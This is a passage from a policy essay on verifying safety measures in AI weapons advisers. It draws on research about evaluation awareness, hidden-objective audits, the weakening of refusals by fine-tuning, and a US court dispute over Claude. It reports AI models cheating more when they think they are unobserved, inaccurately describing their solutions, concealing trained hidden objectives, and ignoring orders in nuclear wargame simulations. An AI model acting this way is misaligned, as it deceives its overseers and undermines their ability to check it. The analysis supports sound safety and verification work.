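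A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating, because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions inaccurately and the automatic graders that flagged them seemed wrong at first.

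The arithmetic of a test score shows why this is a problem for inspectors. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test orders as tests, refuses a share *r*₁ of those and refuses a share *r*₂ of the others, its score is

*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

Suppose the weapons adviser recognises 96% of the forged orders as tests and refuses them all, but refuses only half of the rest. Its score would be 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 98%. An inspector would see it fail one time in 50, but an enemy whose order did not look like a test would succeed half the time. Only the 96% resembles a published figure. AISI did not find that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the score alone could not rule out such behaviour.

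Awareness of testing can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were only part of the simulation. An AI adviser might similarly pass on a forged order because it thought it was in an exercise. Inspectors are more likely to catch this kind of failure, since it shows up in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

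With full access, inspectors could make their tests more realistic by inserting forged orders into recordings of the adviser's ordinary work. They could then compare its answers with and without a hint that it was being tested. A model whose answers did not depend on the hint would have what cheema calls evaluation invariance, and its awareness of being tested would matter much less. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its guidelines for its models. The comparison fails if the model recognises the recordings as a test even without the hint, because it would then behave well in both versions. Inspectors would need an independent way to tell when the model believed a situation was real, and tools that read its internal activity are the obvious candidates.

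### What deeper access has added

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answer that the automated judges used in training would wrongly rate highly. The model tended not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and used tools that pick out recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find the objective.

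The experiment is encouraging for inspectors, but it was small, with only four teams and one model. The training data also contained strong clues, because the researchers had taught the model its objective partly through documents written for that purpose. A state that wanted to hide a fault in its refusal training would be very unlikely to hand over such documents.

AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark from Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, covers more cases. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that they do not confess when asked. An AI investigator examined them with various sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model in many different ways. How hard the behaviour was to find depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, and further training against confession made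 it harder to find. Access to the weights therefore seems less useful when the investigator lacks good tools for using it, and an opponent who prepares for the audit can make it less useful still.

Reviews of real companies' evidence suggest something similar. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

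Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the extra access did not change their overall conclusion.

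The argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous would do little to reassure a rival worried about an AI weapons adviser. An adviser that officers already trust could do enormous damage with one bad recommendation, even if it lacked the great skill a model might need to evade a company's controls and cause a catastrophe on its own.

An inspector could also combine several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does. The report claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each line of evidence alone supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is sensible if they fail independently. Four independent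 checks that each missed a fault 20% of the time would all miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if evaluation awareness caused two of them to fail together, the figure would rise to 0.8%, and if it caused all four to fail together, to 20%. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

METR has had more access in other reviews. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received non-public evidence about the risk of sabotage by an earlier model. In the autumn, it saw a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning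 threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot judge it for themselves. The assessment was not about refusal training, but inspectors of a weapons adviser could well end up in the same position, with all the evidence they asked for and no agreement about what it means.

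Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the current talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make standard claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on companies' benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to game them. This objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model has no hidden aims. Two states could define precisely what counts as a forged order and agree on how often a model must refuse one, which would at least give inspectors a definite claim to test.

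### Whether AI has anything like a neutron count

Inspectors who held neutron detectors against Soviet missile canisters could measure a physical signal. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but give only their own views, argue that AI has no equivalent signal and that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, cannot yet provide one.

Fujimoto and Benz support the argument with simulations in which language models played national leaders. In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In later simulations by Xu and colleagues, some of 12 newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if two states signed an agreement and then let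 such models guide their decisions, neither could verify that the other's model would keep to it. The simulations used general-purpose models that are now old, in invented scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how often a specially trained adviser would fail. They do show that a model can disregard an order, and an inspector would need to predict such behaviour.

Interpretability researchers can answer part of this. A model's internal activity is a set of numbers, and an inspector with the weights can record every one of them exactly, as often as necessary. This is better access than any inspector has had to a warhead. Researchers can also test what some of these numbers mean. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in 13 open chat models, refusal of harmful requests depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they strengthened the pattern, the models refused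 even harmless requests. An inspector could look for a similar pattern in the weapons adviser and check whether it appeared whenever the adviser received a forged order. The 2025 auditing experiment shows that researchers can test such instruments by planting a fault and checking whether the instrument detects it.

Training determines how a pattern inside a model relates to the model's behaviour, and the host controls the training. The Soviet Union could not change the relation between a warhead and the neutrons it gives off, because physics fixes it. A pattern that reliably accompanies refusal in one model may mean something else in the next version, or in a model whose developer has prepared it for inspection, so inspectors would have to recalibrate their instruments for each model. The pattern also appears only in response to a particular input, so inspectors would still have to guess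 which forged orders an enemy might send.

Fujimoto and Benz set a rather high standard by asking for evidence that all experts would accept. Seismologists never offered anything like that during the test-ban negotiations, yet governments eventually agreed on limits they found acceptable. A rival might accept an instrument that was often right if both sides knew its error rate. For refusal training, nobody can yet state that rate with any confidence.

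### How later training can undo a refusal

Even if inspectors overcame all this and satisfied themselves that the adviser refuses forged orders, their finding would apply to only one set of weights. When engineers later train the model on something else, perhaps reports from a new radar, they reduce its errors on that task by adjusting the same weights that produce the refusals.

A little calculus shows what can go wrong. Let *L* measure the model's errors on the new task and *R* its tendency to refuse forged orders. Each small step of training moves the weights in the direction that reduces *L* fastest, and the refusals change by approximately

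Δ*R* ≈ −η ∇*R* · ∇*L*

Here η is the size of the step, and the gradients ∇*R* and ∇*L* are the directions in which changing the weights would raise *R* and *L* fastest. The refusals stay the same only if these two directions are at right angles. The new task does not ensure this, because *L* does not measure how the model responds to forged orders. If the new examples reward the model for answering promptly and fully, each step may make it slightly more likely to comply with any request, and these changes can add up over thousands of steps.

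Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could weaken the safety training of leading chat models, and that training on harmful examples weakened it more. Developers can reduce this weakening by mixing refusal examples into every later round of training, but they then have to repeat the tests to find out whether this worked.

New standing instructions or data sources could also weaken the refusals, and a hash of the weights would not reveal the change. Fujimoto and Benz recommend more research on tamper-resistant safeguards, which would keep working after further training. If such safeguards worked against a state with its own engineers and plenty of computing power, inspectors could rely on an earlier test for longer.

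### What could pass inspection today

With full access, inspectors could already verify the lock to about the standard engineers expect of other safety equipment. They could verify that the refusal training took place and that it works on the orders they try, but not that it would work on an order an enemy chose.

| Measure | What inspectors with full access could establish today | What they could not |
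|---|---|---|
| Two-person lock | That it is present and stops every order without two valid codes | That officers will never share their codes |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has altered past entries; that test orders appear in it | That the adviser's recorded reasoning is the real reason for its advice |
| AI monitor | That it runs, and which messages it sees | How often it would miss a new kind of failure |
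| Refusal training | That it took place; the refusal rate on the test orders | The refusal rate on unfamiliar orders, or when the model thinks the situation is real |
| Absence of hidden aims | That several methods of searching found none | That there are none |

A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore do best to apply its main requirements to the lock and the log, and treat tests of the refusals as extra evidence. Two officers could still approve bad advice, but the states could reduce that risk by requiring the officers to have a second source of information that does not pass through the adviser.

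A blind trial with planted faults could show that refusal training had become verifiable. One group would prepare many versions of an AI adviser, some sound and some with refusals that failed in rare situations, and would train the faulty ones to behave well whenever they recognised a test. Inspectors with full access would then try to identify the faulty versions. If they caught all of 59 faulty models, they could be 95% confident of missing fewer than one in 20 faults of that kind, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. They would also have to clear nearly all the sound ones, because false accusations against honest states would soon wreck an agreement. A rival would not have much reason to trust the result until different groups had repeated the trial with faults of their own design, and again after further training.

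## Whether governments can confirm safety measures in their own classified AI

A government can inspect its own AI weapons adviser without a rival's consent. It can give its own inspectors security clearance, order its engineers to cooperate and keep the results secret, which removes most of the fear of exposing weaknesses to an enemy. If it still cannot tell whether the two-person lock works, or whether the model refuses forged orders, it has little to show a rival. Foreign inspectors could start from the testers, test methods and records of a government that can confirm these measures.

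A rival could in theory bring its own test and run it in a sealed environment, even if the host had never properly tested the AI adviser. But few governments would agree to a test whose result they could not predict, particularly if an enemy would learn the result at the same time.

An invented example shows how much the quality of the home test matters. Suppose one adviser in five has a serious fault, and the host truthfully tells its rival that its own adviser passed. If the test passes 95% of sound advisers but also 80% of faulty ones, the chance of a fault after a pass is

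(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The rival initially put the chance of a fault at 20%, so it has learned almost nothing from an honest report. If the test passed only 5% of faulty advisers, the same report would lower that estimate to about 1%.

The United States is the best-documented case. Secrecy would normally hide most of the details, but a contract dispute in 2026 brought some into court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

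### Who may look inside

To examine a secret system, an official needs both a security clearance and a job that requires access. Several groups in and around the Pentagon do work that requires it.

| Who | What they can see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Design, contract and test results | Wants the system in service |
| Military and cloud-company testers | How each model behaves before it enters service | May not see how the developer trained it |
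| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Plans and data from realistic tests of major weapons; reports to Congress | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people in 2025, about half its size |
| Inspector general | Records and staff across the department | The secretary can stop an inquiry that touches war plans or intelligence, but Congress must hear of it |
| Congressional committees | Budgets, briefings and formal notices | Seldom see the system; for the most restricted programmes, reports may go only to each committee's two senior members |
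| Supplier's cleared staff | Whatever the contract allows | The government grants their clearances and can end the contract |

The Pentagon buys its most capable models from companies, so its testers may never see the kind of training records that helped auditors find a model's hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. In the tests Lin described, evaluators sent Claude prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. The department and its cloud providers repeated the tests for each new model, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised them. Such tests can catch many faults, but if a foreign inspector asked the US government for the training records, it might not have them.

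### The review of autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous functions and sets a special review for most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. A weapon that needs this review goes through four steps:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the proposal. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that safety and anti-tamper features reduce the risk of unintended attacks, that there is a plan for testing, and that lawyers have made a first review.
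2. Developers check the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
3. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. They look for evidence that the safety features worked in tests, that operators understand the controls, and that lawyers have finished their review.
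4. After any later change, developers rerun tests to make sure that the safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must go through testing again.

The 2023 update also set up a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

On paper, these steps cover three of the overseer's five questions: whether a measure is present, whether it works and whether it survives updates. A government that followed them would have much of the documentation a foreign inspector would ask for. But the department does not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials conduct them. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and some systems that defend bases and ships are exempt.

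The AI weapons adviser would probably not need the senior review either, because two officers release the weapon. The directive's general testing rules might still apply, depending on whether officials treated the adviser as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would close much of the gap in the directive's coverage.

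National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House issued on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell around 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the update as still pending and calls for tighter definitions.

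### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. These versions had three kinds of protection. Anthropic trained the models to behave reliably. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. A usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the department used the model, so it would have had to learn of any violation from someone else.

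The department had been content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

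On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic to accept by 5 p.m. on the 27th, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

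Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, then gave the formal justification in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site, links this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

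During the lawsuit, the government backed away from the claim about disabling Claude. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the government did not rebut this. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then tests before use. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated the warning about interference during operations, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

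One of the government's most senior technology officials said a supplier had a power over classified systems that, on the undisputed evidence, it did not have. Anthropic corrected him only because it could sue. This is worrying because the government might one day have to vouch for its AI to a rival.

### What the courts decided

The government still feared that Anthropic might train a hidden limitation into a future Claude. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if Hegseth doubted that his tests could detect such a limitation, he could stop buying new versions (Courthouse News). Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block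 US Supply-Risk Label*).

The same doubt applies to safety measures, because a test that cannot rule out a hidden refusal of genuine orders probably cannot rule out hidden obedience to forged ones either. Both would appear only in situations that the testers had not tried. Lin noticed that the government never explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. The government also relied in court on Anthropic's description of those tests while arguing that it could not trust the model.

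Anthropic had to fight two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or covert subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
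| Result | Designation unlawful, and a punishment for Anthropic's public criticism | Designation upheld, two to one |
| Next step | The government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. In its 13 October petition, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case.

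The Washington majority addressed how a government may deal with a model it cannot fully check, though neither court had to decide whether any safety measure worked. Bot Mutiny recounts that the judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Hegseth could therefore drop Claude entirely without examining every use of it in detail. The ruling lets the department remove a model it doubts without first improving its own tests.

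Replacing Claude with another model would not solve the problem, because a rival would have the same doubts about the replacement. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model, and the eight companies whose systems the department chose in May for its classified networks sell models of the same general kind.

### OpenAI's agreement and control by suppliers

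OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted language allowing all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says publicly that the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. According to the company, the contract refers to the law and to Directive 3000.09 as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not weaken the agreement.

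The two companies' arrangements differ most in what the supplier can check. Anthropic had a contractual ban but could not see whether the department kept to it. OpenAI says its own classifiers and cleared staff let it check. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. He was attacking a competitor that had just replaced his company, and no outsider has published a test that would show whether the safeguards work. The public also does not know how much of the department's classified traffic OpenAI's staff can read, or what they may do if they find a violation.

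OpenAI's arrangement looks better for verification, at least in principle. A classifier run by the supplier produces records that an inspector could compare with the programme office's own. But a classifier that can block a request can also stop a military system, and Michael accused Anthropic of having that power.

According to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly report, NSPM-11 bars companies from having the ability to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on, or to prevent its use, without the government's prior approval. A contract that approves OpenAI's classifiers in advance might satisfy this rule. The department could also run the classifiers itself, but then it would lose the only check that does not depend on its own staff.

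The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt models from several suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop a faulty model, but a company that fears losing its contract may hesitate to report a dangerous fault. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

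The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a military risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This concern is reasonable for a live system, but it is a weaker objection to a supplier that can only read the logs. A contract could allow that access without giving the supplier the power to block anything.

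### Tests before release and approval before use

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Classified benchmarks of hacking ability determine which models qualify. Mintz notes that the order does not require developers to get a licence or approval, so a developer can decline.

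The order covers the capabilities of commercial models and does not require anyone to examine safety measures in AI on military networks. It may still help indirectly, because a government that builds classified tests and hires people to run them could later use those tests and staff to check its own systems.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has some of the necessary skills. In 2024, under an earlier name, it formed a task force with defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for national-security dangers. It can also measure how often models refuse malicious requests. In September 2025 it reported that a common method of bypassing safety training made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI did not need the Chinese government's permission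 for the test because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

Much less is public about classified testing. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden assigned classified tests for cyber dangers to the National Security Agency and for nuclear dangers to the Energy Department, but NSPM-11 replaced it. There is no good public account of which classified tests CAISI runs now, or whether it has ever examined a model as the armed forces use it, with its standing instructions, data sources and external measures in place.

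A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, would come closer to the weapons adviser. It would have the defense secretary designate certain uses of AI as "high consequence", including nuclear missions and lethal targeting. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, the main duties would be:

- An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each such use in writing.
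- The Pentagon would have to notify the defence committees 15 days beforehand, or in some circumstances within 48 hours afterwards.
- The Pentagon would have to identify the person or chain of people accountable for each use.
- Suppliers would have to report security breaches within three days and worrying model behaviour within seven.

These duties would create records that public law hardly provides for today. One is a list of high-consequence systems, which would help with the hard problem of undeclared systems. The bill alone would not require anyone to show that a lock worked, since an official could sign an approval after reading a poor test report.

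Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced the bill in June 2026. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, and Senator Elissa Slotkin had similar plans for her own bill. Gillibrand's bill has not become law, and it is unclear whether any of its provisions remain in the defence bill.

### Britain and China

Britain publishes more about testing commercial models than about checking military ones. Its AI Security Institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so the government has people who could test refusal training. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, requires testing throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI, but the ministry publishes few of the results. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee may see secret material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. No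 public document makes clear who outside the ministry would examine an AI system that advises on weapons.

There is even less public evidence about China. Its armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and no independent court or legislature reviews their systems. The 2023 rules under which developers submit generative AI for security assessment apply to services offered to the public. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts and found that the experts worried about their own military's ability to test and evaluate AI. Outsiders cannot tell from journal articles what happens inside secret programmes, and China's internal checks may be stricter than they appear. But a lawsuit like Anthropic's, which exposed an official's mistake about a classified system, seems very unlikely there.

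### Secrecy and outside review

The argument for keeping checks inside the government is strong when the results describe how to defeat a weapon. Each additional reader of a report on refusal training is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. Outsiders may also be slow. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Department of War obtained vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defence officials, unlike a company's engineers, also answer to an elected president.

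However, the same dispute shows how badly internal checks can work when officials are in a hurry. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was also handling the negotiations, wrote it instead. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices to various committees without that discussion, and the record shows no request from the committees for more. Lin also found that the memorandum setting out the reasons was ready one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

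These failures concerned a supplier's contract, and officials may take more care over a system that helps to release weapons. But they would face similar pressures if a commander wanted the adviser in service quickly and a tester had found a fault in its refusals. The secrecy that protects the system from the enemy would then also protect the officials from embarrassment.

Reviewers with clearances but no stake in the programme could reduce both dangers. They could send dummy orders through the lock, try forged orders on the model, and repeat the tests after each update, while keeping the results classified. A rival would not trust the reviewers' reports, because the reviewers would work for the other side. But the review body would have trained staff and tested procedures, and the government could commit to the body's reports with a hash, so that an inspector could later detect any changes.

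The United States already has something similar for nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose cleared staff look for dangers to workers and the public at the Energy Department's weapons plants. By law, the board can get any information about nuclear weapons that it needs for this work, but it cannot review the safety of the weapons themselves. A board for AI weapons advisers would need the authority to review the safety of the AI systems themselves.

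## Whether rival governments want such checks enough to pay for them

Even a government with independent reviewers, good tests and an AI weapons adviser that passed them would have to decide whether proving this to a rival was worth spending money, revealing secrets and perhaps losing military or commercial advantage. Leaders give up almost nothing by promising safe military AI, so the sacrifices they have accepted are better evidence of what they want.

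### Two promises of human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to both governments, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. They did not define human control or provide for declarations, exchanges of data, inspections or any other means of checking.

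The promise probably required little of either side. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022, and neither government has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war by itself. Each state may therefore keep the promise for its own reasons, as it would with a safety measure it wanted regardless of what its rival did. The promise also did not cover AI advice. A president who ordered a launch because an AI adviser recommended it would still have made the decision, so a state could keep the promise while using an adviser that had no refusal training.

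Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

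The Chinese account is vaguer. In the report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, but an inspector would need one text that both governments accept.

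If rival governments did write an agreement, human involvement would be a good place to start. They could require that no order leave the AI adviser's computer until two people have entered codes. Inspectors already know how to test that kind of lock, but they could not yet confirm that the adviser will always recognise a forged order.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Before 2026, the United States and China last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and their officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

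Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House published its own list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), based on the South Korean agency Yonhap, quotes the American list's passage on AI.

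| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same, for SI incidents |
| Means of checking | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American wording probably doesn't limit the talks to machines smarter than people. The passages on AI do not mention weapons. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but doesn't connect this with AI.

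The same Chinese list includes a $30 billion figure for tariff cuts and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but no budget, staff or office for the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would run the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

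Whether the November exchange took place depends on what the two governments meant by that phrase. Yonhap took it to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting happened, and if it was the exchange, its main result was the understanding Bessent described. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue. Two days before the summit, they had announced no separate date, and the Xinhua report does not mention one.

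A working session might have come closer to verification. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If both governments used the same assessments, each could at least repeat them in front of the other. But the Chinese summary did not list this subject, and the governments might never apply an assessment of commercial models to a classified weapons adviser.

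### Why a warning is not a check

The incident channel lets one side notify the other that something has happened. It does not verify whether a claim is true, so a state could use it promptly and honestly for years without showing that any of its military AI had a working lock.

An invented example shows how much the difference could matter in a crisis. American satellites see Chinese missile crews preparing to launch. Beijing calls to explain that its AI adviser raised a false alarm and that the crews are standing down. Before the call, Washington thought there was a 70% chance of an accident. It expects Beijing to make such a call after 90% of real accidents, but also to make one as a ruse before 60% of planned attacks. The chance of an accident after the call is

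(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 78%

The call has helped, but a 22% chance of an attack is still alarming. Suppose the two sides have been exchanging hashes of their advisers' logs, and Beijing can back up its story with log entries that match those hashes. If an attacker could fake this evidence only 5% of the time, and an honest caller could supply it as often as before, the chance that this was an accident rises to about 98%. The caller would have to reveal part of a secret log to get this benefit.

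Silence on the channel is also hard to interpret, since it might mean that nothing has gone wrong, that a government is hiding a failure, or that nobody has noticed one. The two sides may also disagree about what deserves a call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

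The channel is still worth having, but it is weak evidence that the two governments want inspections. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular use of the channel might also create demand for verification, because a government that receives a worrying alert will want a way to check it.

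### Where interest is growing

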